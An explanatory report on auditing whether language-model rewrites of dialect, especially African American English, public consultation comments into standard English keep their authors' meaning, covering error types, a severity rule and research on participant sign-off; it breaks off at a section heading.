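# Checking whether participant comments rewritten in standard English still say what their authors meant

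## What normalising a comment involves and what an audit must show

In a public consultation, a government or other public body asks people to comment on a proposal before it decides. Large consultations draw tens of thousands of free-text comments, and public bodies have begun to use language models to sort and count them. Some first have a model rewrite each comment in standard English, a step called normalisation. In this report, the original is the comment as the participant wrote it, and the rewrite is the model's version.

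Language software works poorly on many dialects, so comments are normalised to let tools for the standard variety process them. But the model may misinterpret a participant's comment, and everyone who later uses the comment will work from the rewrite. An audit checks whether the rewrites still mean what the participants meant.

### One comment from submission to report

In an invented example, a city transport authority in the United States consults on changes to its bus network, and a participant writes, "The 14 be late when I got work." She is writing in African American English (AAE), in which *be* in this position marks something that happens regularly, so she means that her bus is often late on the days she works. The model rewrites this as "The 14 bus was late when I had work." The rewrite is fluent and keeps the bus, the lateness and the job, but it describes one late bus instead of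 a recurring problem.

A second model then sorts the rewrites into themes. Of the two that could fit, "unreliable service" and "individual incidents", it picks the second, which is right for the sentence it received. A dashboard counts the comments under each theme, and the authority reports a number of complaints about unreliable service that is one too low. Readers of the report see only the count, and an official who clicks through to the comments sees a rewrite that matches its label. To notice the change, someone has to open the original and know what *be* means in it.

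A reader who takes AAE for careless standard English will not notice even then, because the model will seem to have corrected a mistake. Linguists rejected that view long ago. In December 1996 the school board of Oakland, California, decided to recognise the variety that many of its African American students spoke, and a public row followed. The *Linguistics Society of America (LSA) Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) called the variety "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties". The Conference on College Composition and Communication, an association of college writing teachers, takes the same position. So normalisation is closer to translation than to proofreading. Standard English can express the participant's meaning ("The 14 is usually late when I have work"), but a writer has to understand the original to choose those words.

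The later stages of this pipeline are already in government use. Consult, a tool that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) is developing, handles the sorting and counting. Its first live test was a Scottish Government consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025) reports that the tool identified themes across six open questions and then sorted individual responses into them. Public Sector Executive's *Government AI Tool delivering efficiency improvements* describes a later consultation in which it sorted more than 50,000 responses in two hours for £240. Experts spent 22 hours verifying the results, an average of about 1.6 seconds per response. DSIT's *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* announced that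 major consultations would soon go ahead without officials reviewing every response individually, though they would still review the themes and the sorting through a dashboard.

*Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports that reviewers in the Scottish test left the tool's themes unchanged for 60% of responses and changed something in the other 40%, yet the differences had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes. This is useful for an official who only wants the ranking, but it also means that a stable ranking is no evidence that the tool correctly identified what any particular person meant.

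### Fidelity, fluency and accuracy on a later task

Fidelity is how well the rewrite keeps what the participant meant. Fluency is how well the rewrite reads as standard English. Accuracy on a later task is how often a model working from the rewrite reaches the right label or decision. The sentence about the 14 bus has full marks for fluency, and the theme model labelled it correctly, but it fails on fidelity.

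In *Dialect Normalization using Large Language Models and Morphological Rules*, Dimakis, Pavlopoulos and Anastasopoulos (2025) had models rewrite regional Greek proverbs in Standard Modern Greek. One northern proverb means "God and the neighbour". A model with an ordinary prompt rewrote it as "Neither God nor the neighbour", because a regular northern sound change makes the definite article look like the standard word for "neither". The output was fluent but reversed the meaning. The model rewrote the proverb correctly when the researchers applied a short list of spelling rules for the dialect before calling it.

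They also asked three native speakers to score form and meaning separately, each from 1 to 5. With GPT-4o, adding the rules raised the form score from 4.46 to 4.68 and the meaning score from 4.26 to 4.62. The gain in meaning was the larger one, and a rating of fluency alone would have missed much of it. (A mean of 4.62 still leaves open how many proverbs came out reversed. An average can be high while a few items are badly wrong.)

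The researchers then used the rewrites in a later task, guessing which region a proverb came from. They scored it by F1, a figure between 0 and 1 that combines precision (the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). The best classifier's score fell from 0.33 on the dialect text to 0.13 on the rewrites. It fell because the classifier had been relying on spelling and dialect forms, which normalisation removes, and not because the rewrites carried meaning less well. A faithful rewrite can therefore do badly on a later task, and an unfaithful one can do well if the lost meaning has no bearing on the label.

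This matters for reading the most developed recent proposal for rewriting text before analysis. Arbuzov, Dave and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Then Focus*, work with transcripts of customer-service calls. Their "statement normalization" breaks a call into short first-person statements, each of which makes sense without the rest of the call. The rules are sensible ones, and a consultation could adopt them almost unchanged:

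- The model may "resolve and restate, never … invent or expand". It replaces a pronoun only when the surrounding turns already supply the person or thing meant, and it restates every number, price, date and name exactly.
- Each speaker's stance stays as it was, so a refusal remains a refusal.
- Each statement keeps the number of the turn in the call from which it came, so that a reader can go back to the source.

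Rules of this kind describe a faithful rewrite, but the test in the paper does not settle whether a model followed them. The researchers trained classifiers to decide whether the company should stop offering a product to a caller. Two people annotated 80 calls, and the reported scores come from the 66 on which they reached consensus, including 17 where the offers should stop. F1 was 0.7879 from raw transcripts and 0.8235 from normalised statements. These scores mean that the classifiers found 13 of the 17 calls from raw transcripts and 14 from normalised statements, a difference of one call, with three false alarms in each case.

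A larger sample would make the F1 comparison more reliable, but F1 would still not measure fidelity. Arbuzov and colleagues also gave the same normalised calls to nine language models that had no training for the task. One model's F1 rose from 0.4545 to 0.5833 when it read the full set of statements instead of the raw transcript, while another's fell from 0.7000 to 0.6250. Both models read the same statements, so the difference reflects how well each could use them rather than how faithful the statements were. The paper's larger comparison, on 16,050 calls, has a different weakness, because the model that wrote the statements also supplied the labels. If it misread a caller, the same error could appear in both the statement and the label, and the test would count it as a success.

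One of the paper's own examples shows how normalising a comment can remove an ambiguity. In a synthetic call, an agent asks whether the customer knows the company's mobile service, and she answers "no, I'm good for now". The normalised statement is that she is not interested in the service right now, with the tag "refuse". The researchers present this as correctly preserving a refusal instead of softening it into a deferral. That may be right, but "for now" could just as easily mean she was putting the matter off, and only she could confirm which she meant. The researchers themselves write that fidelity to the source needs independent evaluation.

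Any such evaluation needs the original comments, each linked to its rewrite. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026), a set of guidelines for building dialect resources with language models, recommends storing the raw spelling, the normalised spelling and the mapping between them, with a note wherever the mapping loses information. In its example, normalising Gulf Arabic *chinna* to *kinna* erases a difference in pronunciation. A model that rewrites whole sentences doesn't leave a list of substitutions like this, so a consultation cannot reverse its rewrites by rule, but it can keep every original and link each rewrite to it.

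### What light editing does to a text

A model told only to tidy a comment's language may still change its meaning. Two studies from 2026 found that models change more than the instruction suggests, though neither study used dialect comments.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared students' revisions of 86 essays about self-driving cars with revisions by three language models. The students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT, and revised them after receiving feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the models the first drafts and the same feedback under five instructions, one of which was to revise for grammar. They measured the changes with embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts are close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a little, in various directions, while the models' revisions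 moved them further and in a common direction.

The most telling evidence is one student's sentence, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons, perhaps America is not ready". A model given the grammar instruction rewrote this to say that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America is not ready until the cars can be introduced efficiently. The revision reverses the student's weighing of pros and cons, drops "perhaps", and adds a condition the student never set. An official who relied on it would record the student's view incorrectly.

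How often this happens is much less clear, and the wording of the prompts matters more than the paper's summary suggests. The prompt for the condition labelled "minimal" told the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, but did not ask for minimal edits. Without the expert's feedback, that prompt produced embedding shifts of 0.347 for gemini-2.5-flash and 0.240 for gpt-5-mini, compared with 0.039 and 0.051 for the grammar prompt, also without feedback. So a narrow instruction on its own keeps a model much closer to the text. A normalisation prompt falls somewhere between the two because it has to allow changes to grammar and wording throughout the comment, and its error rate cannot be inferred from these figures.

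van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, asked whether a better prompt solves the problem. He gave 300 personal narratives to three current models under three instructions: improve the story while preserving its meaning, simply rewrite it, or improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone. He then measured 13 features of style, among them contractions, first-person pronouns and word length. The unit is Cohen's *d*, which expresses a change as a multiple of the ordinary spread in the data; by convention 0.8 is already large. The average effect was 1.11 for "improve" and 1.16 for "rewrite". The voice-preserving instruction brought it down to 0.76, a cut of about a third.

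That is a real gain, but most of the effect remains, and some of it goes beyond style. Even under the voice-preserving prompt, words that mark reasons, such as "because", became rarer. In one story, the rewrite under that prompt gave a narrator who liked to keep people happy a "deep, almost instinctive need" to see them doing okay, which is a stronger claim than the original. Texts closer to speech also lost more on at least one measure, contractions, which fell most in oral history transcripts and least in written recollections that were already fairly formal. Dialect comments probably resemble the transcripts more, though van Nuenen leaves dialect to future work.

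Abdulhai and colleagues treat movement in the embedding space as a change of meaning. van Nuenen used the same encoder, found average similarities of 0.84 to 0.90 between originals and rewrites, and concluded that the style had changed but the meaning had largely survived. The figures are not directly comparable, but the interpretations conflict, probably because embeddings reflect both style and meaning. A more formal tone alone may produce a large shift, while reversing a claim that one thing outweighs another may produce hardly any. Both studies show that asking for light editing does not guarantee a light edit. Neither gives a rate of serious errors, which are changes that would lead a reader to record a different position, fact, condition or strength of feeling.

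### An invented consultation

No published study gives an error rate for AAE comments in a consultation, so the arithmetic in the rest of the text uses invented numbers. The bus consultation receives 40,000 comments: 2,400 in AAE, 3,600 from people writing in a second language, and 34,000 from everyone else. The error rates are assumptions chosen to make the effect of unequal rates easy to follow.

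| Speaker group (invented) | Comments | Assumed serious error rate | Serious errors | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 2,400 | 8% | 192 | 28% |
| Second-language writers | 3,600 | 4% | 144 | 21% |
| Others | 34,000 | 1% | 340 | 50% |
| All | 40,000 | 1.7% | 676 | 100% |

Overall, about one comment in 59 is misrecorded. But comments in African American English (AAE) make up about 6% of the total and about 28% of the errors, and a participant who writes in AAE is eight times as likely to have her view misrecorded as someone in the largest group.

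In a real consultation, the error columns of that table are unknown, and the audit must first fill them in. It must compare rewrites with the originals, because checking them only against theme labels would miss the error in the sentence about the 14 bus. It must also count serious errors for each speaker group, because an average score hides them. A well-drawn sample can estimate that 8% of AAE rewrites are wrong, but correcting the record means finding all 192 of them, which requires some check of every AAE comment.

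An audit can check in four ways whether a rewrite keeps the author's meaning. In sign-off, participants approve, correct or reject the rewrite of their own comment. A semantic-equivalence metric automatically scores how close two texts are in meaning. In a round trip, auditors translate the rewrite back into the dialect and compare the result with the original. Adjudicators who speak the dialect can also judge a sample of rewrites against their originals. Reporting error rates by speaker group then shows whose comments are most often rewritten wrongly.

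## Deciding which changes of meaning count as errors

Two auditors can agree that a rewrite changed the original and still disagree about whether the change matters. The audit needs a list of changes to look for and a rule for deciding which are serious before anyone can say that 8% of the rewrites of AAE comments contain a serious error.

### Ten kinds of change

Each row below pairs an invented comment from the bus consultation with a rewrite that gets it wrong.

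| What changed | Original (invented) | Faulty rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Position for or against | "Y'all can keep that new route." | "You should keep the new route." |
| Negation | "Don't nobody want that stop moved." | "Some people do want that stop moved." |
| Who did what | "The driver told my mama the ramp was broke." | "My mother told the driver that the ramp was broken." |
| Time and aspect | "They been cut the Sunday bus." | "They have just cut the Sunday bus." |
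| Quantity | "I pay two fares each way now." | "I now pay two fares a day." |
| Conditions | "Move the stop if y'all put a bench there." | "Move the stop. A bench would also be nice." |
| Strength of feeling | "I'm begging y'all, don't cut the night bus." | "I would prefer to keep the night bus." |
| Tone | "Bless them drivers, it ain't on them the 14 is a mess." | "The drivers are not responsible for the problems with the 14." |
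| Personal testimony | "I done lost two shifts behind that bus." | "Late buses can cost people work." |
| Added or dropped content | "Put the 22 back and leave the fare alone." | "Please restore the 22, which many residents rely on." |

In the first row, "you can keep it" means that the participant doesn't want the route. In the testimony row, *behind* means "because of", and the rewrite replaces the participant's evidence that she lost two shifts with a general remark, which an official can treat as one more opinion. One rewrite can contain several of these changes, so the auditor should note every kind that applies but count the comment only once in the error rate.

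Conditions are easy to lose because even a good rewrite can be given a tag that omits them. In one of the customer-service calls that Arbuzov and colleagues normalised, a customer wants to wait until after a house move before taking a phone line, and plans to get a cell phone then. The normalised statement keeps the condition ("I will wait until I move"), but its tag is "refuse". A count of the tags would therefore include a refusal from a customer who had only postponed the decision. The researchers point out that judging the customer's stance may require both the deferral and the later plan to buy.

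Misread pronouns can cause errors about who did what. *EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on standard test questions in several dialects of English, including a set that asks which person or thing a pronoun refers to. The model DeepSeek-v3 got 81.69% of these right in standard English and 54.83% in AAE, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. The test itself may account for some of that drop. GPT-4o wrote the AAE versions, and the researchers discarded any that stayed close to the standard wording, so a few questions may have lost the clue needed to answer them. Still, when the model answered without step-by-step reasoning, only one of the other eleven sets, made up of grade-school mathematics problems, showed such a large gap between the two varieties.

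### How AAE grammar leads to misreadings

The model incorrectly rewrote habitual *be* in the comment about the 14 bus. AAE speakers can also leave the verb out, but this changes the meaning. "The 14 late" means only that the bus is late now, so a model that rewrites both forms as "the 14 is late" removes the difference between them.

Stressed *been*, which linguists call remote-past *been*, puts an event well in the past, so "They been cut the Sunday bus" means they cut it a long time ago. With an activity that is still going on, it emphasizes how long the activity has lasted, so "I been riding the 14" can mean the participant has ridden it for years. Without the stress, the same sentence may just mean "I have been riding the 14". Few people mark stress when they type, so even a reader who speaks AAE cannot always tell which meaning the participant intended.

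Existential *it* means the same as standard *there*, so "It's no bench at Grant Street" means "There is no bench at Grant Street". The word-for-word version, "It is not a bench at Grant Street", is grammatical but has a different meaning.

Negative concord uses two or more negative words to express one negation. "Don't nobody want that stop moved" means that nobody wants it moved, and a model that treats the two negatives as cancelling out reverses the meaning. The word order can also mislead a model, because in standard English a sentence that opens with "don't" or "can't" is usually a command or a question.

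Other errors come from words that have different senses in the two varieties, such as *faded*, which can mean "high", and *behind*.

The main study of how models handle these features when they rewrite AAE is now three years old. For *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023), Deas, Grieser and colleagues collected 346 AAE texts from tweets, Reddit, interviews, focus groups and hip-hop lyrics. Four AAE speakers wrote a standard English counterpart for each, keeping the meaning and tone as close as they could. The researchers then had models do the same and asked AAE speakers to rate a sample of the models' versions, mixed with the human ones, from 1 to 5.

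| Who wrote the standard English version | Meaning | Tone | Resemblance to standard English |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE speakers | 4.53 | 4.67 | 4.99 |
| Flan-T5, trained on 72 of the pairs | 4.45 | 4.61 | 3.61 |
| GPT-4 | 3.96 | 4.21 | 4.74 |
| ChatGPT | 3.80 | 4.19 | 4.67 |
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 4.04 | 4.62 |

When GPT-4 instead rewrote standard English as AAE, it scored 4.67 for meaning, so it seems to have had trouble with reading AAE rather than with rewriting in general. Flan-T5, a much smaller model, came close to the human writers on meaning, but its output resembled standard English the least. It probably kept the meaning partly by leaving much of the text unchanged, so the next model would still receive much of the dialect that normalisation was supposed to remove.

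The paper's examples of misreadings are more useful to an auditor than the averages:

- "He faded" means "he's high". Flan-T5 left the words as they were, and a reader of standard English would not know what they meant.
- "Been wilding since a juvi" means that the speaker had been wild since youth. ChatGPT wrote "since my time in juvenile detention", which gives the speaker a period in custody. Deas and colleagues also count its "have been" as a misreading of remote-past *been*.
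- "It used to be broken controllers" means that there used to be broken controllers. GPT-4 wrote "It used to be that controllers would break", and none of the models read this use of *it* correctly.
- One speaker used a form of a racial slur to refer to himself or herself, an established use in AAE. GPT-4 removed the word and put "someone" in its place, so the remark was no longer about the speaker.

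On manual inspection, the same models seemed to interpret *ain't*, double negation and habitual *be* correctly. This is reassuring because these include two of the best-known features of AAE, but a model may still get some instances wrong, so errors like the invented one with the 14 bus are still worth checking for.

Newer models do well on those two features in a different kind of test. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) used 100 excerpts from recorded interviews and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini whether each contained a given feature. With the researchers' own prompts, the models found every excerpt with habitual *be* and every one with multiple negation, but they also gave many false positives. When Gemini ran without its reasoning mode, two out of three of its reports of multiple negation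 were wrong.

Those perfect scores come from only 14 speaking turns with habitual *be* and 12 with multiple negation, all labelled by one linguist, and the team had no AAE speaker to check the labels. The prompts also named and defined the feature, which a normalisation prompt usually wouldn't do. Recognising habitual *be* when asked about it is easier than choosing the right standard tense for it while rewriting. De Timmerman and colleagues did not test remote-past *been* or existential *it*, so their results don't show whether newer models still make the 2023 mistakes with them. An audit's sample should include comments with both.

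### Shortening, padding and softening

Rewriting can also add or remove material for reasons unrelated to dialect. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, had openly available models improve argumentative texts and compared the results with the originals on 57 automatic measures. The models shortened the longer texts by between 4.66% and 37.39% on average, mostly by merging sentences. They lengthened a set of very short arguments by 40.18%, apparently by adding detail. Consultation comments are often short too, so added detail may be a bigger risk for them than cuts. The percentages should not be applied to normalisation, because asking a model to improve an argument invites more of these changes than asking it to normalise one.

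When a text cited sources, Llama 3.1 sometimes added invented references. In a consultation that would be a serious error, because it attributes evidence to a participant who never offered it. In another case, Llama 3.1 left unchanged a badly explained claim that a self-driving car might drive down a flight of stairs. Huber and Niklaus treat this as a failure to improve the argument, but it is the right behaviour for normalisation, because participants are entitled to have the authority read the argument they made, even if it is weak.

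The study's sentiment figures include changes that few readers would notice. Llama 3.1 made the sentiment more negative in 46.16% of texts and more positive in 27.44%, with the rest about the same. Any change of more than 20% counted as a shift, but the originals averaged about 0.13 on a scale from −1 to +1, and 20% of that is less than 0.03. Huber and Niklaus conclude that the models moved the texts towards a neutral tone and left their meaning unchanged. The evidence that meaning was unchanged is weak, because their semantic measures covered sentiment, coherence and rhetorical structure, and a text can keep all of those while one of its claims changes. They also read a sample by hand, but only ten texts from each dataset.

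A larger test with a newer model has a similar problem. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite 17,479 AAE tweets in standard English, and an automatic classifier to label both versions positive, neutral or negative. The label changed for about 19% of the tweets, including 357 that went from negative to positive. Some of those rewrites may well have softened the feeling. But the researchers also found that language models often label the AAE and standard versions of a tweet differently even when the translation appears sound, so a changed label may reflect how the classifier handles dialect. A changed label is a reason to check the comment, but only comparing the rewrite with the original can show whether the feeling changed.

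Profanity is the clearest case of softening. When GPT-4 rewrote AAE in a study by Deas and colleagues, it removed 84% of the words on a list of offensive terms, which the human writers had been told to keep. Removing these words explains only part of the lost meaning. GPT-4's rewrites into standard English scored 1.29 points lower for meaning than its rewrites into AAE when the texts contained such words, and 0.56 points lower when they didn't.

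### A rule for severity

Deas and colleagues gave their judges no definition of "meaning" or "tone" because they wanted each judge's own reading, so the scores are hard to turn into an error count. For example, one original in the paper jokes that "moms" are always buying groceries as if for a nuclear winter. GPT-3 and GPT-4 both changed mothers in general to one particular mom. Their rewrites were otherwise nearly identical, yet one scored 4.0 for meaning and the other 2.0.

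*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* provides a closer precedent for an audit. Three AAE speakers compared 2,000 of the tweets with their rewrites and chose between "same meaning", "partly the same meaning" and "meaning changed". The paper's 91.3% figure is how often all three gave the same answer, not the share of rewrites they found faithful. Three options is about the right number, but "partly the same" could cover both a rewrite that drops a joke and one that drops a condition.

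People running a consultation can count a change of meaning as an error if it would alter what a reader records. The comparison is between a hypothetical reader who understands the dialect and sees only the original, and another who sees only the rewrite. Each would note the participant's position, the facts reported, any conditions, and the strength of feeling.

- None: only the form of the language has changed.
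- Minor: the two readers' notes match, but some nuance, tone or emphasis has changed.
- Serious: the notes differ on position, fact, condition or strength of feeling.

Strength of feeling needs a few fixed levels, such as mild, firm and urgent, or every softened adjective will count as a serious error. The notes also have to be more detailed than the theme labels. If a participant says they pay two fares each way and the rewrite says two fares a day, both versions would go under "fares", but an official who quoted the rewrite would be reporting something the participant never said.

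Here is the rule applied to six more invented comments.

| Original (invented) | Rewrite | Severity | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ain't nobody checking them stops at night, and it ain't no lights." | "No one checks the stops at night, and there are no lights." | None | Most of the wording changes, but the complaint is the same. |
| "That new map is trash." | "The new map is very bad." | Minor | Some contempt is gone, but both are firm criticism. |
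| "I guess the new route okay." | "The new route is okay." | Minor | The reluctance is gone, but both readers record mild support. |
| "I been told y'all about that stop." | "I have been told about that stop." | Serious | She complained long ago, and the rewrite has someone telling her. |
| "They need to stop the 14 at the clinic." | "They should end the 14 route at the clinic." | Serious | The original could also be asking for a new stop. |
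| "Sure, cut the 14. We'll all just walk to work." | "I support cutting the 14. We can all walk to work." | Serious | A sarcastic objection has become support. |

The clinic comment is hard to classify because the model's interpretation may be correct. The change still counts as serious, since a reader of the original would record "unclear" and a reader of the rewrite would record a definite request. Auditors should mark these cases separately from known misreadings because the authority can resolve them differently, by asking the participant what she meant. The original was already in standard English, so it did not need rewriting. If an ambiguity makes no difference to what a reader would record, settling it is at most a minor change.

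The rewrite of the last comment changed only the tone, but the sarcasm it removed was the only sign of the participant's position, so a reader would record her as holding the opposite view. Severity under this rule depends on what the reader would record, whatever the kind of change, so this error is not minor. An auditor working quickly down the list of ten kinds might still mark it minor, because most changes of tone are.

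The rule also separates the published examples by seriousness. The invented time in juvenile detention is clearly a serious error. Changing controllers that were broken to controllers that would break is closer to minor, but the difference between one fault and repeated faults could matter if the comment is about the state of the equipment.

### When the position survives but the voice does not

People disagree about whether it is an error for a rewrite to lose only the commenter's voice while keeping the position, facts, conditions and strength of feeling.

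The practical argument against counting the loss of dialect as an error is that normalisation is supposed to remove dialect. If it counted, nearly every rewrite of an AAE comment would fail, and the audit could no longer distinguish a system that misreads 8% of those comments from one that misreads 1%. The participant's own words also still exist if the authority has kept the original.

But people have reason to care how a public body presents their words. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites interview and survey research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful and wanted to choose when a model uses AAE. Having the model rewrite comments in AAE would not solve this. One of the same studies, as cited by De Timmerman and colleagues, found that African American users felt alienated both when writing tools failed to recognise the dialect and when they tried to imitate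 it. A more careful prompt would not be enough either, since van Nuenen's instruction to preserve voice reduced the change in style by only about a third.

The harder objection is that voice can carry content. Deas and colleagues cite earlier work by Grieser, a linguist on their team, which found that African American speakers discussing race-related subjects may use African American English grammar to emphasize race without mentioning it. In an invented example, a participant says of ticket inspectors, "They be on us at Grant Street." The rewrite "They often check us at Grant Street" keeps the place and the frequency. But the participant may have meant that inspectors single out Black passengers, and a reader of the rewrite is less likely to see that.

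If a reader who knows the dialect would record that complaint from the original, its loss is already serious under the rule. But the reader might be guessing. Not all African Americans speak AAE, and not everyone who speaks it is African American, so an official who inferred a complaint about race from grammar alone could be inventing a position, just as a model could. Where the wording leaves real doubt, the auditor should ask the participant, as with the comment about the clinic.

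In the remaining cases, it makes sense to record loss of voice separately and leave it out of the serious error rate. It still needs recording because it affects participants unequally, as those who already write in standard English have much less to lose. The authority can also avoid some of the harm by quoting the original comments, with the participants' permission, whenever its report uses someone's words.

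## Asking participants to review and approve the rewrite

In the invented bus consultation, only the participant who wrote "They need to stop the 14 at the clinic" knows which of its two meanings she intended. Sign-off means showing her the rewrite and asking whether it says what she meant. This works only if she replies, reads the rewrite closely and is willing to object. Research on people reviewing accounts of their own views suggests that many won't do all three.

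### Where the author's authority stops

The participant is the best authority on what she meant. She can say, for instance, whether the *been* in "I been riding the 14" was stressed. If an auditor who speaks AAE interprets her comment differently than she does, the auditor should normally accept her explanation.

A participant can have trouble judging how an official will read the rewrite of her comment. She already knows that the 14 bus is late most weeks, so she may read "The 14 bus was late when I had work" and mentally add "usually." An official who doesn't know this will record one late bus.

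Her review is also less reliable after several weeks, because she may not remember exactly what she meant, or she may have changed her mind because the authority has published a new map. If she edits the rewrite to match her current view, the edit is useful to the authority but isn't evidence that the model misread her comment. She may also approve a rewrite that changes her meaning because it sounds better than what she wrote.

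Interview research shows how these motives mix. Hagens, Dobrow and Chafe (2009), in *Interviewee Transcript Review*, emailed 51 senior people in Canadian health care the transcripts of their interviews and invited corrections. Twenty-two replied, and 16 of them made a total of 342 changes. Only 39 of these corrected transcription errors. In 204 places the interviewees tidied their grammar or reworded a point, in 43 they added something new, and in 39 they removed something they had said, usually an opinion. Several were uncomfortable about the grammar of their own speech. (A researcher had already checked each transcript against the recording, so the interviewees had fewer errors left to find.)

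Participants may edit a rewrite to add new points as well as to correct it, so an authority that counted every edit as a model error would greatly overestimate the error rate. In *The psychological process and support needs of HIV-positive individuals*, two researchers reviewed each change to a transcript and used it only if they agreed that it clarified the interview and added no new information. An authority can sort edits in the same way, using clarifications to correct the rewrite and recording new points as a further comment. After the consultation has closed, however, accepting new points would give the people who reviewed their rewrites a second chance to comment that nobody else had.

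### Who answers a request to review

Member checking means taking transcripts or findings back to participants, and the share who respond varies widely. In *Co-developing a Mental Health and Wellbeing Chatbot With and for Young People*, a researcher asked 15 interviewees at the end of a phone call whether they wanted a copy of the transcript, and two did. In *Digital Health Needs of Women With Postpartum Depression*, 7 of 31 focus-group members took part in an optional review. In the HIV study, the researchers gave all 15 participants a printed transcript in a sealed envelope within a week of the interview. All of them responded, 12 without changes.

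These differences suggest that giving people the text works better than asking whether they want it. But the studies are small, and their participants differed in many other ways. All the participants had also spent time talking with a researcher. Someone who typed two lines into a web form has no such relationship with the authority and is probably less inclined to reply.

People who do reply rarely object. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), 12 interviewees read a 15-page report and then discussed every finding with the researchers, who asked them whether it matched their experience and whether anything was inaccurate, overstated or missing. Their feedback added explanation, but the researchers did not have to change any of their interpretations. The discussions cannot show whether the interpretations were sound or the interviewees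 were polite, because nobody knew in advance which findings, if any, were wrong.

### Approval without noticing

Psychologists have tested what happens when people review an account of their views that is definitely wrong. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. When participants turned back to the first page of the survey, a hidden paper slip had come away, exposing reversed versions of some statements beside their original ratings. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to agree that it should be permitted. The researchers asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, including two that had been reversed.

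Participants caught 41.3% of the reversals at the time, and 47.2% counting those they mentioned only when the researchers questioned them afterwards. The first figure is the better comparison for sign-off. Of all participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of a view they had just given. The researchers call this failure to notice a reversal "choice blindness". Participants caught more reversals when their opinions were strong, but they still missed 31.4% of the reversals of ratings at the ends of the scale.

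Participants asked to sign off on a rewrite should have some advantages over those in the experiment. They know that a model has rewritten their comment, and the request can include both versions, whereas the experiment hid the change. A bus passenger also probably knows her own complaint better than participants in the park knew the sentences they were rating, which researchers had written. But Hall and colleagues reversed whole positions, and many serious errors in rewrites are much smaller, such as turning a recurring problem into a single event. Their figures do not give a detection rate for rewrites, but they make it unsafe to assume that people notice when someone misstates their view.

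*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment whose setup is closer to asking participants to approve a rewrite. A chatbot asked open questions, sorted each answer into a category, and immediately asked some of the respondents whether the category was right. Respondents confirmed 92% to 96% of the categories, depending on the question. Three human coders, judging samples of 100 answers by majority vote, agreed with only 61% to 91%. The gap was widest for news sources and for the reasons behind people's views of the economy, where respondents confirmed 96% of the categories and the coders 67%.

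Barari and colleagues attribute the gap to acquiescence bias, the tendency to say yes to whatever a survey proposes. Another possible explanation is that the respondents knew what they meant and the coders did not. However, the coders put between 10% and 40% of answers under "none of the above", depending on the question, while respondents chose that option less than 5% of the time. This favours the researchers' explanation, because it seems unlikely that so many vague answers had a definite meaning that only their authors could see, although some probably did.

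### Approval of text that sounds better

People can also read a text closely and approve it because they prefer it to their own. In the largest recent study of this, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 UK adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. A model then produced its own paragraph from the writer's rating, bullet points or full text, and the writer had to make any edits needed for it to reflect their opinion. Writers edited only 23% of these paragraphs, mostly lightly. They preferred the model's version to their own in 63% of cases, and in just over half of those they said it reflected their opinion better.

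Readers who did not know how the paragraphs were written rated the writers, on scales from 0 to 100, as 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions, 7.8 points more confident and 3.7 points less angry when they had used AI than when they had worked alone. The odds that a reader took the writer for a native English speaker were about four times as high with AI. These comparisons exclude cases in which writers liked the model's paragraph less than their own. The differences were smaller, but did not disappear, when the model had the writer's full paragraph, which is the situation most like normalisation.

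Approval shows that a participant accepts a text as hers, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that the text means the same as the original. The writers in the study told the researchers that they did not want to seem more extreme, yet they approved text that made them seem so. A participant is entitled to decide that someone else's wording represents her better, and an authority could accept the rewrite on that basis. But if a model makes thousands of comments a little more confident and less angry, each participant may find her own version acceptable while the authority gets the wrong picture of the public mood.

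Two other studies are often cited as evidence that people can check a model's version of their views, and both measure acceptance. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired 1,574 supporters and opponents of stricter US gun laws for online chats. In some chats, GPT-3 offered one partner three more polite or more understanding ways to phrase a message before they sent it. That person could send a suggestion, edit any message, or send the original. The paper reports that participants accepted 1,798 of 2,742 offers, about two-thirds. However, its analysis of tone gives the total number of replaced messages as 899, exactly half of 1,798, and the paper does not explain the difference.

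Argyle and colleagues confirmed that the rephrased messages were more polite than the originals and covered the same topics in the same proportions. This test could not show whether each message kept its meaning, because a message for background checks and one against them share a topic. The rephrasings were also meant to change the tone, and in a consultation a softer tone can be a serious error. The most useful finding for sign-off is that participants turned down many of the rephrasings they were offered when they could keep their own words with one click.

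In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), 500 Americans talked with GPT-4 about a difficult question, such as how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 asked about choices they had made and what they paid attention to when making them, then wrote a short "values card", which they could edit until they were satisfied. 97% arrived at a card. The researchers later arranged the cards in a network showing which values participants considered wiser, and 89% agreed that their card had a fair place in it.

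Neither percentage measures fidelity, because nobody independently compared the cards with what people had said in the chats. The method had participants describe their own experience before they saw the model's version, which is worth copying. But the method took a median of 15 minutes, far longer than most people would spend checking a short comment about a bus.

### Designing the review

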